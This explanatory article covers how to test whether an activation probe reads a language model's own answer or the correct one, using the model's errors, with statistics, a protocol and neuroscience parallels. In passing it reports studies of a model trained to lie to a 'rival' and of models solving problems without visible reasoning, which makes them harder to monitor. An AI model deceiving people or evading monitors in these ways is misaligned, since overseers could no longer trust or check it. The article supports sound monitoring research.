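# Testing whether a probe reads a language model's own answer or the correct one, using cases where the two differ

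## What a probe that predicts a model's answer might be reading

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It uses them to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, whether a prompt is harmful, or the answer the model is about to give. Probes that predict answers interest people who monitor AI systems because the prediction can be made before the model has written anything. Their results are easy to misinterpret, though, because a capable model answers most test questions correctly, so a probe that detects only the correct answer scores almost as well as one that reads the model's own answer. The two probes' predictions should differ when the model makes a mistake or when its output differs from the truth for some other reason.

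Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 900 of them right. A researcher trains a probe on its activations, and the probe predicts the model's answers 90% of the time. The probe might be reading the model's answer with a little noise, or it might be reading the correct answer. A probe that always gave the correct answer would also score 90%, because it would agree with the model on the 900 questions the model gets right and disagree on the 100 it gets wrong.

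### Activations and where researchers read them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token position. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states in many papers. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. Kazei saved the vectors at a single token position, including the input to the first layer, which gave 29 vectors per question, or nearly 60,000 numbers.

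Researchers often probe the activations at the last token of the prompt. In models of this type, each position has access only to the text up to that point, so the last token is the first place where the model has the whole question, and none of the answer exists yet. At the final layer, the model multiplies the activation vector at this position by a matrix to score every possible next token, so the first token of the answer comes directly from that vector. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a model additions such as "327+471=" and read the activations at the equals sign. This is a sensible place to look for the model's answer, but the activations there also combine whatever else the model has worked out about the question, so a probe could be reading something other than the answer.

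### Training and scoring a probe

The simplest design is the linear probe, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits to Alain and Bengio in 2016. It multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here the x's are the d activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. For a yes/no question, a score above some threshold counts as a yes.

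To find the probe's weights, a researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the activations for each and attaches a label, for instance the answer that the model went on to give. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights until the scores separate the "yes" examples from the "no" examples as well as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on questions left out of training. Sun and colleagues trained on 70% of 800 additions and tested on the other 30%. Kazei split the questions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been the test set. Researchers normally repeat the whole procedure at every layer, but choosing which layer to report by its test score partly selects for luck. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose between acting and abstaining, avoids this problem by using only the training data to choose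 the layer.

Training a probe finds a weighted sum of the model's activations that predicts the labels, whatever the labels mean. If the labels are the model's answers, and the model is right nine times in ten, a probe that reads the correct answer already matches nine labels in ten. If the correct answer is also easier to find in the activations than the model's own answer, training may produce a probe that mostly reads the correct answer and matches few of the remaining labels.

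Accuracy can also overstate how well a probe works when one label is much more common than the other. In Kazei's data, Qwen3-1.7B refused or wrongly answered 549 questions, and 73% of these were wrong answers, so always guessing "wrong" would be 73% accurate. Many studies therefore report the AUC, or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kazei's probe for telling refusals from wrong answers reached 0.944, so it puts a random refusal and a random wrong answer in the right order about 94% of the time.

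However, the AUC doesn't show whether the probe in the 1,000-question example reads the model's answer or the correct one. If yes and no are equally common and the model's errors fall evenly on both, a probe that outputs only the correct answer still has an AUC of 0.9 against the model's answers.

### What the score could reflect

Suppose one of the questions is whether 391 is prime. It is not (17 × 23 = 391), but the model answers yes. A probe could track several quantities here, and researchers use the word "target" for the one they train or test it on.

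The correct answer is the one that the question and the facts imply, and the model's answer is the one it outputs. For the question about 391, the correct answer is "no" and the model's answer is "yes". A probe can also predict whether the two answers match. This is called a correctness probe, and it predicts "right" or "wrong" instead of "yes" or "no". A good correctness probe would predict "wrong" for the question about 391.

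Sun and colleagues trained probes for all three targets on the same kind of activations from Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, changing only the label. Their better probes scored above 90% on each target, so a high score for one does not rule out the others. They also raised the possibility that the activations hold only the two numbers in the sum, and that the probe for the correct answer learns to add them.

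A probe might also be reading surface cues, which are features of the input that correlate with the label in a particular data set but don't amount to an answer, such as the question's length, its subject or the presence of certain words. In Kazei's data set, for example, all 147 of the model's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ends, and nearly all questions of that kind name a year. A probe could therefore predict refusals fairly well by detecting a recent date. Kazei asks of the probe, "Does it read the model's state, or the question?" The same worry applies to correctness probes, which may detect signs that a question is hard for models in general rather than anything this model has computed.

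### Sorting the questions by whether the model is right

A two-by-two table sorts the 1,000 questions by whether the model is right and whether the probe gives the correct answer, with counts for two imaginary probes. Probe A always gives the correct answer. Probe B reads the model's answer but misreads it one time in ten, whether the model is right or wrong.

| | Probe gives the correct answer | Probe gives the incorrect answer |
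|---|---|---|
| Model right (900 questions) | Probe matches the model. A: 900, B: 810 | Probe does not match the model. A: 0, B: 90 |
| Model wrong (100 questions) | Probe does not match the model. A: 100, B: 10 | Probe matches the model. A: 0, B: 90 |

Both probes match the model's answer 900 times. When the model is right, its answer is also the correct one, so a probe that matches one matches the other, and a miss shows only that the probe is noisy. On the 100 questions the model gets wrong, a probe can match at most one of the two answers. These questions are the disagreement set, the test items on which two candidate targets have different values. A probe that tends to match the correct answer there is truth-following, and one that tends to match the model's answer is output-following. On yes/no questions a probe must match one of them, but with more options it can match neither.

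The number of test items where the model's answer differs from the correct one depends on how the researcher builds the set. Sun and colleagues used 800 additions, of which the model got half right and half wrong. On a set like that, a probe that always gave the correct answer would match the model's output only half the time.

### Why the difference matters

An answer key, a calculator or a stronger model that reads the question could make the same predictions as a purely truth-following probe, without using the model's activations. The probe's predictions also fail exactly when the model errs. For example, a probe might be meant to warn when a model that approves or rejects payments is about to make a bad approval. If the model is about to approve a fraudulent request, a truth-following probe predicts "reject", because that is the right decision, and gives no warning. The same probe appears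 very accurate on routine requests, because the model decides those correctly.

A probe that tracks the correct answer can help catch errors when the model's activations contain a correct answer that it does not output. One of Sun and colleagues' error detectors uses one probe for the model's output and another for the true sum, and predicts a mistake when the two differ. The mistake is to assume that a probe tracking the correct answer is reading the model's own, and then to conclude that the model had chosen its answer before writing any reasoning.

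That conclusion matters more as models write out less reasoning to inspect. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did this on competition mathematics that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.

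### Other checks on probes

Doubts about probes predate their use for predicting a model's answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers used probes between about 2016 and 2019 to catalogue the linguistic information in neural networks, from sentence length to syntactic categories. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of the probes' accuracy was due to the network and how much to the probe itself, which might have learned the task from its training labels.

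Hewitt and Liang's remedy was the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real labels, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. Random labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging with the activations of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control. Its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn almost any labelling of words.

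*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves control tasks about as well as anything can, by returning the label a word had in training and, for unfamiliar words, the most common label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when random activations replaced those of a trained model, so the control score depends partly on the activations and does not measure the probe alone. A more basic limitation is that control tasks don't show whose answer a probe reads. Correct answers, unlike control labels, are not random, so a linear probe can be highly selective and still give the correct answer every time the model is wrong.

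A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives the prompt's text but not the model's activations. The one in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is the same kind of classifier as the probe, but its inputs are counts of the prompt's words, with extra weight on words that few prompts contain. Other baselines in the study use pairs of neighbouring words, short runs of characters, or only the prompt's length. Kazei fits four baselines, some of which also receive the question's subject area and a rating of its expected difficulty, and attributes to the activations only the probe's improvement over the strongest baseline. In *Why2Speak* that improvement was modest before the model had written any reasoning and substantial afterwards, so a probe that predicts the answer before any reasoning may be picking up features of the prompt rather than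 a decision the model has already made.

Beating such a baseline rules out only the cues that the baseline can use, and a word count doesn't help decide whether 391 is prime. A probe can therefore beat the baseline easily by reading a correct answer computed in the model's layers rather than the model's own answer. A stronger text-only predictor, such as a second language model, might correctly classify 391 as composite, but it would then be a truth-follower itself.

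Researchers can also intervene by changing the activations and observing the output. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs, and the vector's direction can come from the probe's own weights. If the model's behaviour shifts consistently, Barez and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction influences it, though they caution that adding one vector may disturb several features at once. Researchers can also remove features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations behind a truth probe into many features and deleted some of them while the model, instructed to deceive, judged statements true or false. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe. Much of what a probe uses may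 therefore have little effect on what the model does.

Intervening on a probe's direction doesn't settle whether the probe reads the model's own answer or the correct one. A model that works out the truth usually outputs it, so a direction that carries the correct answer may well strongly influence the output. Steering along that direction would change the model's answers, but a probe that read it could still fail to predict the model's answer whenever the model is wrong.

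## What a probe's scores on wrong answers can and cannot show

On questions with two possible answers, three numbers determine how often a probe agrees with the model and how often it agrees with the truth: the model's accuracy, a; the rate at which the probe gives the correct answer when the model is right, c; and the rate at which it does so when the model is wrong, e. Probe A, the truth-follower in the table above, has c = 1 and e = 1, and Probe B, the output-follower, has c = 0.9 and e = 0.1. Testing a probe on questions the model gets wrong is an attempt to measure e.

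### The arithmetic for two-way questions

The questions the model gets right add ac to both agreement rates. On its errors, the probe matches the model exactly when it misses the truth. Therefore:

agreement with the model = ac + (1 − a)(1 − e)

agreement with the truth = ac + (1 − a)e

difference between them = (1 − a)(1 − 2e)

The probe's performance on the model's right answers, c, cancels out of the difference between the two agreement rates. The difference is proportional to the model's error rate and can't exceed it, so it is at most 10 points if the model is 90% accurate and 2 points if it is 98% accurate. Here are both rates for three imaginary probes, all with c = 0.95.

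| Probe | Agreement with model / truth, a = 0.90 | Agreement with model / truth, a = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-following, e = 0.95 | 86.0% / 95.0% | 93.2% / 95.0% |
| Evenly split, e = 0.50 | 90.5% / 90.5% | 94.1% / 94.1% |
| Output-following, e = 0.05 | 95.0% / 86.0% | 95.0% / 93.2% |

When the model answers 98% of questions correctly, the probe that follows the correct answer and the probe that follows the model's answer differ by only 1.8 percentage points in their agreement with the model. With 1,000 test questions, each agreement figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so overall agreement barely distinguishes the two probes, even though they behave in opposite ways on the model's errors.

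If a paper reports the model's accuracy and how often the probe agrees with the model and with the truth, a reader can calculate e without seeing the individual errors. Suppose the model is 90% accurate, and the probe agrees with the model 92% of the time and with the truth 86% of the time. Dividing the difference, 0.06, by the model's error rate, 0.10, gives 1 − 2e = 0.6. So e = 0.2, and the probe agrees with the model on 80% of the model's errors.

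Many papers give only the agreement with the model, which still sets a lower limit on output-following. Since c can't exceed 1, the questions the model gets right contribute at most a to the agreement rate, and any excess must come from errors:

1 − e ≥ (agreement with the model − a) / (1 − a)

If a probe agrees with the model on 92% of questions and the model is 90% accurate, the probe must match the model on at least 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of the model's errors. Out of 1,000 questions, at most 900 of the 920 matches can come from the 900 the model gets right, so at least 20 must come from the 100 it gets wrong. The true share could be much higher. If the probe matched the model on 97% of its right answers (c = 0.97), it would match 47% of its errors. If agreement is at or below the model's accuracy, the bound is uninformative, because a probe that reads only the correct answer could have produced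 the score.

### A ceiling on the AUC

The AUC has a similar ceiling, though it depends on an assumption that often fails. One can treat the model's answers as a copy of the correct answers in which some labels are wrong. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derived how such corruption changes the measured AUC. Let p be the share of the model's "yes" answers for which "yes" is correct, and q the share of its "no" answers for which "yes" is correct. Their result then gives:

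AUC against the model = (p − q) × AUC against the truth + (1 − p + q)/2

For a perfect truth reader, the AUC against the truth is 1, and the right-hand side reaches its ceiling of (1 + p − q)/2. In the earlier example with balanced answers and errors, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, so the ceiling is again 0.9. With unbalanced answers it can be much lower. Suppose the model says "yes" 100 times and "no" 900 times, and 50 answers of each kind are wrong. Its accuracy is still 90%, but p is 0.5, q is about 0.056 and the ceiling is 0.72. It would therefore be a mistake here to compare a probe's AUC directly with the model's accuracy, as readers may do with published probes that predict answers before any written reasoning.

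The formula assumes that, among questions with the same correct answer, the probe's scores have the same distribution whether the model is right or wrong. A truth reader whose scores are less extreme on hard questions breaks this assumption. For example, it might score easy questions 0.9 when the correct answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no, and hard questions 0.6 and 0.4. It then ranks every true "yes" above every true "no". If the model gets all the hard questions wrong and no others, and they make up a tenth of the total, the probe's AUC against the model's answers is 0.99, even though it does not read those answers. This is because it ranks a pair in the wrong order only when the model is wrong about both questions. An AUC above the ceiling therefore only suggests that a probe reads the model's answer, and a researcher still needs its scores on the questions the model got wrong.

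Restricting the AUC to errors removes this problem. On two-way questions, a wrong answer is always the opposite of the correct one. Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a probe's AUC against the truth and its AUC against the model's answers therefore add up to exactly 1. The probe in the last example would score 1 against the truth and 0 against the model's answers. The calculation requires errors in both directions, because if the model never wrongly says "no", there are no pairs to rank.

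### More than two possible answers

With more than two options, three rates replace the single rate e: the shares of the model's errors where the probe matches the truth, the output or neither. They add up to 1, so a researcher has to report at least two of them. A probe that matches the truth on 30% of errors could match the output on anywhere from 0% to 70% of them.

The lower limit on output-following still works, and it is more informative when the test set contains many errors. The addition probes of Sun and colleagues predicted only the first digit of the result, out of ten options, and the model was right on half the set. Their better probes for the model's output reached about 92%. If the held-out questions had the same balance, right answers account for at most 50 points of that, so these probes matched the model's wrong digit on at least 84% of its errors. The probes trained on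 the true sum exceeded 90%, and the same calculation shows that they matched the true digit on at least 80% of errors. Each set of probes therefore followed the target it was trained on.

Chance levels also depend on the number of possible answers. A random guess among ten digits matches the model's answer 10% of the time, so a 30% match rate on errors would be well above chance, whereas on a yes/no question it would be well below. But wrong answers are rarely random. The circular probe, one of the designs Sun and colleagues used, converts an angle into a digit, so a slightly noisy reading of the correct answer lands on a neighbouring digit. If the model's mistakes are also usually off by one, such a probe will often match the model's wrong answer by accident. A fair test compares how often the probe picks the model's wrong digit with how often it picks the digit equally far from the correct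 answer on the other side.

### Other pairs of targets

Researchers can run the same test on any two targets that sometimes differ. A correctness probe, for example, might track whether an answer is right or whether the model would judge it right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled eight answers to each question, kept one right and one wrong answer where both occurred, and asked the model whether it believed each one. Lu then compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe for correctness should rank the rejected right answers higher, and a probe for the model's judgement should do the reverse. In all eight transfers between mathematics and film trivia, a direction fitted only to correctness labels followed the model's judgement.

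*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes a set of this kind for multiplication. The probe is meant to detect whether the model relies on the partial products it writes down. The researchers labeled each case by corrupting those products and checking whether the final answer changed. In some cases the model relied on partial products it had miscalculated, and so gave a wrong answer. A probe that had only learned to detect correct answers would give these cases low scores.

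### Which questions to train on

If the model answers every training question correctly, the labels for its own answers and for the correct answers are identical, so training on either set produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. He studied it in a game where the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are the same. One version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, trained by reinforcement learning, lied to the rival every time. A probe trained to read the bit on ally trials had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. This low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth, because a probe trained on both kinds of trial read the bit from the same activations with an AUC of 1.000.

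That comparison is limited because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and, since the prompt states the bit, may be reading a retained copy of the input. It still shows that a very low score for one probe isn't evidence that the information is gone. High accuracy where the targets agree also doesn't show which target a probe reads. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials their AUCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

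Training a probe only on the model's errors creates a different problem on two-way questions, because the correct answer is always the opposite of the model's. The probe can learn to detect the model's answer and reverse it, predicting "no" whenever the model is about to say "yes". It will then match the truth on every held-out error, and the researcher would report that the activations contain the correct answer even when the model gets it wrong, although the probe has found only the model's own answer. Testing the probe on questions the model answers correctly would reveal the problem, because the probe would get all of them wrong.

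Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Masked by Consensus* when they compared probes on questions that one model answers correctly and another doesn't. They trained the probes on all the questions and selected the disagreements only at test time, because a probe trained only on the disagreements could exploit the inverted signal. The same solution works for a single model's errors, because in a training set where the model is right 90% of the time, a probe that reversed the model's output would get 90% of the labels wrong.

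A set with very few errors again comes close to perfect aliasing, so adding more errors also helps. If the model is right on half the training questions for each of the two correct answers, its output carries no information about the truth, and a probe learning the correct answer gains nothing by copying or reversing it. A flexible probe might still use the output if it could also read some sign that the model is wrong, by reversing the output only when that sign is present. A linear probe can't do this from those two features alone, since it can only add them up. Jayabahu makes the same argument about the ally and rival roles in his game.

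### Errors are harder and less balanced

The questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder than average, and a probe may be less reliable on them. For example, a probe that tracks the correct answer might be 98% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on hard questions. If all the model's errors are on hard questions, this probe will match the model's answer on 40% of them without reading any part of the model's output. An equally unreliable probe that tracks the model's output would match on 60%. A result near 50% may therefore come from a noisy probe of either type, or from one that mixes the two signals.

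The best comparison is with questions of similar difficulty that the model gets right. Suppose the probe gives the correct answer on 60% of those. It should also be correct on about 60% of the model's errors if it follows the truth, but on only about 40% if it follows the model's output. Matching for difficulty narrows the gap between these two predictions, so the test needs more errors to tell them apart.

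Ashuach and colleagues considered this objection to their results because AUCs were much lower on their disagreement sets than on the full data. They replied that greater difficulty should hurt all probes alike, but probes on another model's activations lost more than probes on the model's own. This is a reasonable defence of a comparison between two probes, but it doesn't help interpret the value of e for one probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that, for correctness probes, comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes difficulty as a factor.

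A model's errors can also be mostly of one kind. Suppose a model says "yes" too often, so that 90 of its 100 errors are false yeses. A useless probe that always says "yes" would match the model on those 90 and seem to follow its output closely. Scoring the two kinds of error separately reveals the problem, because the probe matches all the false yeses and none of the false noes, for an average of 50%. The AUC within errors would also be 0.5.

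Jayabahu found a related artefact in the models' behaviour. Two models trained to lie to rivals did so on 46.5% and 53.5% of trials. He split the trials by the true bit and found that each model gave rivals the same answer every time, which was false about half the time because the bit was 0 about half the time. The overall rates could be mistaken for a half-learned habit of deception, but the answers did not depend on the true bit, so a probe's score on those trials would be little evidence about deception. He recommends always splitting error rates by the correct answer.

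### How many errors a test needs

A model that is 98% accurate makes about 12 errors on 600 questions. If a probe matches the model's answer on 9 of them, its estimated match rate on errors is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 91%. The true rate could therefore be around half or close to 90%. With 75 matches out of 100 errors, the interval is about 66% to 82%, which excludes an even split. But at 98% accuracy, it takes about 5,000 questions to collect 100 errors.

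Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by using weaker models or harder questions. The disagreement sets of Ashuach and colleagues ranged from 142 of about 1,000 questions in a school mathematics benchmark to 2,967 of about 10,000 harder problems. Lu had between 249 and 2,146 conflicting responses for each model and subject. Keeping every error but only some of the right answers makes the set more balanced but adds no errors, so the interval on e stays the same.

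Wrong answers to the same question, or to near-copies of it, are not independent, so 200 wrong answers from 50 questions may provide an amount of evidence closer to 50 cases than to 200. Lu computed intervals by resampling whole questions, which keeps all the conflicting responses to a question together. The training and test sets also need to be split by whole question. Otherwise, a probe can score well on a test question because it was trained on the same one.

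### Wrong answer keys

Some apparent errors are correct answers marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. These cases are common among the apparent errors even though they are rare among all questions. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of a set of two-way questions, and the model answers 95% correctly whether or not the key is right. The model is wrong and the key is right on 4.85% of questions (0.97 × 0.05), and the model is right and the key is wrong on 2.85% (0.03 × 0.95). The apparent errors therefore make up 7.7% of the questions, and about 37% of them are mislabelled.

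A probe that reads the truth perfectly would agree with the model on all the mislabelled questions, because the model's answer there is the true one. A researcher relying on the key would record that the probe follows the output on 37% of errors. The distortion grows as models improve. At 99% true accuracy with the same keys, about 75% of apparent errors are mislabelled, so a probe that reads only the truth would appear to follow the output on most errors. Wrong keys have little effect on the results for a probe that does follow the output, because it matches the model whether or not the key is right. They are therefore unlikely to undermine a finding that a probe follows the truth, but they can undermine a finding that it follows the output.

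A researcher who can estimate the share of errors that are mislabelled can roughly correct for them. Suppose a probe appears to match the model on 60% of errors, 37% of those errors are actually correct answers that were mislabelled, and the probe is almost always correct when the model is. The mislabelled answers then account for about 37 of the 60 points. The other 23 come from the 63% of errors that are real, so the probe matches the model on only about 37% of real errors (23/63). This reverses the conclusion that the probe usually follows the model's output when the model is wrong.

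These rates are realistic. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from fifteen widely used benchmarks. In most of them, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions or answer keys. About 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was flawed. One question in another set states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the key lists 2. The researchers inspected only questions that at least one model had missed, so the benchmarks may contain more flaws than they counted. This matters less for a probe test, which mainly requires checking every apparent error.

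When there are too many errors to check by hand, statistical screening can help decide which to check first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a method from educational testing that models how ability and difficulty affect each answer. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. But discarding every flagged question would also discard some of the model's real errors, perhaps the most surprising ones.

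In an October 2026 study of failures in mathematical reasoning, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues found that their stored labels marked some correct answers as wrong, for instance when the model wrote "true" and the answer key had "yes". Correcting the labels lowered their correctness probe's miss rate, the share of wrong answers it predicted were right, from 79.7% to 77.9% on problems that an 8-billion-parameter model almost never solved. A drop was expected, because some correct predictions had been counted as misses. It was small because most failures on these hard problems were real.

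The effect was larger in another part of their study, which used one failed attempt per problem. There, 20.3% of the 8-billion-parameter model's supposed failures and 13.6% of a smaller model's were not verified failures. Problems that the larger model apparently couldn't solve made up 43% of all the problems in the analysis but 65% of those with grading faults. A faulty answer key can make every correct attempt count as a failure, so the problem looks impossible.

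### Errors and the cues that cause them

Without random sampling, the prompt determines both the model's answer and its activations at the end of the prompt. When the model gives a wrong answer, something in the prompt led to it. A probe that reads this misleading cue will match the model's answers on the errors just as well as a probe that reads the answer, so the test cannot distinguish the two, even with perfect answer keys and thousands of errors.

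A model's wrong answers can show whether a probe follows the model's output or the truth, but not whether it detects the output itself or something that caused it. For example, a model asked whether 391 is prime might wrongly say yes because 391 has no small factors such as 2, 3 or 5. A probe that detected only the absence of small factors would also predict "yes", and the researcher would count it as output-following.

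The model's right answers can rule out some of these cues. The number 299 has no small factors either, but it equals 13 × 23. If the model correctly calls it composite, a probe that relies on the absence of small factors would still predict "prime", which doesn't match the model's answer. Researchers can check for cues more systematically by training a text-only baseline on the model's answers and scoring it on the same errors as the probe. If the baseline matches the model on 70% of errors and the probe on 75%, cues in the wording could explain most of the result. No baseline can exclude every cue, because the model itself is a function of the prompt that perfectly predicts its output.

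The ideal experiment would keep the prompt fixed and change only the answer. Jayabahu notes that this is impossible at the position he probed, just before the answer, because the prompt fully determines the activations there. The experiment would require changing the activations directly or probing after the model has written something.

Sampling doesn't solve the problem at that position either. Many systems choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. The activations before the first generated token are identical on both runs, so they can carry the odds of each answer but not which one will be drawn. Similarly, Subhnil and colleagues prove that, partway through written reasoning, a probe may estimate the expected outcome from the text so far but can't recover the actual outcome if that still depends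 on chance.

Sampling answers can make a probe that accurately reads the model's own answer look as if it tracks the truth. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with a probability of 70% on every question. A probe that perfectly reads the answer the model favours will always predict the correct one, so it will match the truth on the 30% of samples that come out wrong. The test should therefore define the model's answer as its most probable one, as Jayabahu does, or compare the probe's scores with the probability of each answer. Repeated answers to one question become useful once the model has written different text on each run, since the activations then differ too.

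### A protocol for the test

1. Choose the targets before training. Record the model's most probable answer, or the probability of each answer, rather than a single random sample.
2. Collect at least 100 errors for the test set if possible, with both kinds of error on two-way questions. Check the key for every apparent error, and for a random sample of the answers marked right.
3. Split the data by question. Train on right and wrong answers together, with extra errors if they are rare, and train one probe on the model's answers and another on the correct answers. Choose the layer without using the test set.
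4. Report the model's accuracy and the probe's match rates on right and wrong answers, with the number of questions behind each. With more than two options, include the share of errors on which the probe matches neither answer.
5. Break down the results on errors by the correct answer, and give the AUC within errors. Compute confidence intervals by resampling questions.
6. Compare the errors with right answers of similar difficulty, and score a text-only baseline on the same errors.
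7. Describe a probe that matches the model's wrong answers as output-following. To claim that it reads the answer itself, add an experiment that separates the answer from the cues in the prompt.

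## Error trials in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before anyone trained probes on language models. In a typical experiment, they train an animal to report something about a stimulus, such as which way some dots are moving, and record its brain activity as it responds. A well-trained animal is usually correct, so activity that predicts the stimulus also predicts the choice. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* (Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki, 2017) illustrates this with two imaginary neurons. One responds only to rightward motion, like a truth-following probe, and the other receives only signals about the animal's decision to choose "right", like an output-following probe. Their firing rates look much the same when plotted against the stimulus.

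### Choice probability

One way to test whether neural activity reflects an animal's choice or only the stimulus is to hold the stimulus fixed and see whether the activity still predicts the choice. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) did this in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, using 299 neurons from four monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. The neurons were in the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area where each neuron fires most for one direction of motion, its preferred direction. When a neuron fired more than usual, the monkey was more likely to choose that neuron's preferred direction. This held even across repeats of identical stimuli, as Urai and Murphy (2016) point out in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*. It also held for stimuli with no net motion, for which neither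 answer was correct.

Researchers measure this relationship with the choice probability:

choice probability = P(r₁ > r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the neuron's spike counts on two random trials with the same stimulus, r₁ from a trial where the animal chose the neuron's preferred direction and r₂ from one where it chose the other direction. This is an AUC with the animal's choice as the label, so 0.5 means no relationship between spike count and choice. The values are usually close to 0.5. *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex* (Laamerad, Liu and Pack, 2023) puts the average in most earlier studies at around 0.55.

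A neuron's activity can differ between correct and error trials without predicting which way the monkey will choose. Suppose a neuron fires less when the monkey is inattentive, and inattention causes errors. The neuron will fire more on correct trials, which are trials where the monkey chose "right" if the motion was rightward and "left" if it was leftward. Its choice probability for "right" is therefore above 0.5 for rightward motion and below 0.5 for leftward motion, and the average is about 0.5.

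A neuron with a choice probability above 0.5 may still follow the stimulus more than the choice. For example, a neuron might fire about 20 spikes for rightward motion and 10 for leftward motion, plus one more whenever the monkey chooses "right". Its choice probability is above 0.5 for both stimuli. But on errors it fires about 20 spikes when the motion is rightward and 11 when it is leftward, so a decoder that took anything above 15 as "right" would nearly always output the true direction. Choice probability shows whether activity carries any information about the choice beyond the stimulus, while testing a decoder on errors shows whether its output matches the stimulus or the choice.

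Choice probability can also mislead if researchers work out a neuron's preferred direction from trials on which the animal was making choices. If the neuron responds strongly to the choice, the choice determines its apparent preference, and its choice probability is automatically above 0.5. Zaidel and colleagues found neurons like this in the ventral intraparietal area of monkeys that reported whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead. Some of them fired more for leftward headings but also more for rightward choices, and the effect of the choice was strong enough to make them appear to prefer rightward headings.

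Zaidel and colleagues separated the two effects by calculating partial correlations, which estimate how firing varies with the choice after accounting for the heading, and with the heading after accounting for the choice. Choice signals dominated in the ventral intraparietal area and heading signals in the dorsal medial superior temporal area, although neurons in the two areas had similar tuning during the task. The method needs trials where heading and choice differ, and the study had them because the monkeys often misjudged headings close to straight ahead.

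### The response made and the response required

A decoder that combines many brain signals is closer to a probe than a single neuron is. Charles, King and Dehaene (2014), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Action, Intention, and Error Detection*, trained separate linear decoders for the response a person made, the response the task required, and whether the two matched. The first two correspond to the model's answer and the correct answer, and the third corresponds to what a correctness probe predicts.

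Participants saw a digit for 16 milliseconds and pressed a button with one hand if it was smaller than 5 and with the other if it was larger. Letters then appeared around the digit's position and kept participants from seeing about half the digits. An unpleasant sound followed slow responses, so participants hurried and made mistakes. After each trial they reported whether they had seen the digit and whether they thought they had made an error. The researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields with 306 sensors and its electrical activity with 60 electrodes. They kept only six of the 13 volunteers, those who had made at least 20 errors with each hand.

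Because correct trials far outnumbered errors, a decoder trained on the required response could have scored well by detecting which hand moved. The researchers therefore sorted the trials into four groups by required and actual response, and gave each trial a weight:

weight = N / (4n)

N is the total number of trials and n is the number in that trial's group. If there were 360 correct trials and 40 errors for each hand, a correct trial would have a weight of 0.56 and an error a weight of 5. All four groups then count equally, so the hand that moved carries no information about the hand that should have moved. But weighting doesn't add error trials, so just 80 trials would have half the total weight in the fit.

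When participants had seen the digit, the decoders for the response made, the required response, and accuracy all beat chance in all six participants. When participants had not seen it, the decoder for the response made still worked, but the decoder for the required response failed in all six and the accuracy decoder failed in five. Charles and colleagues concluded that people detect their errors by comparing what they are doing with a conscious representation of what they should do.

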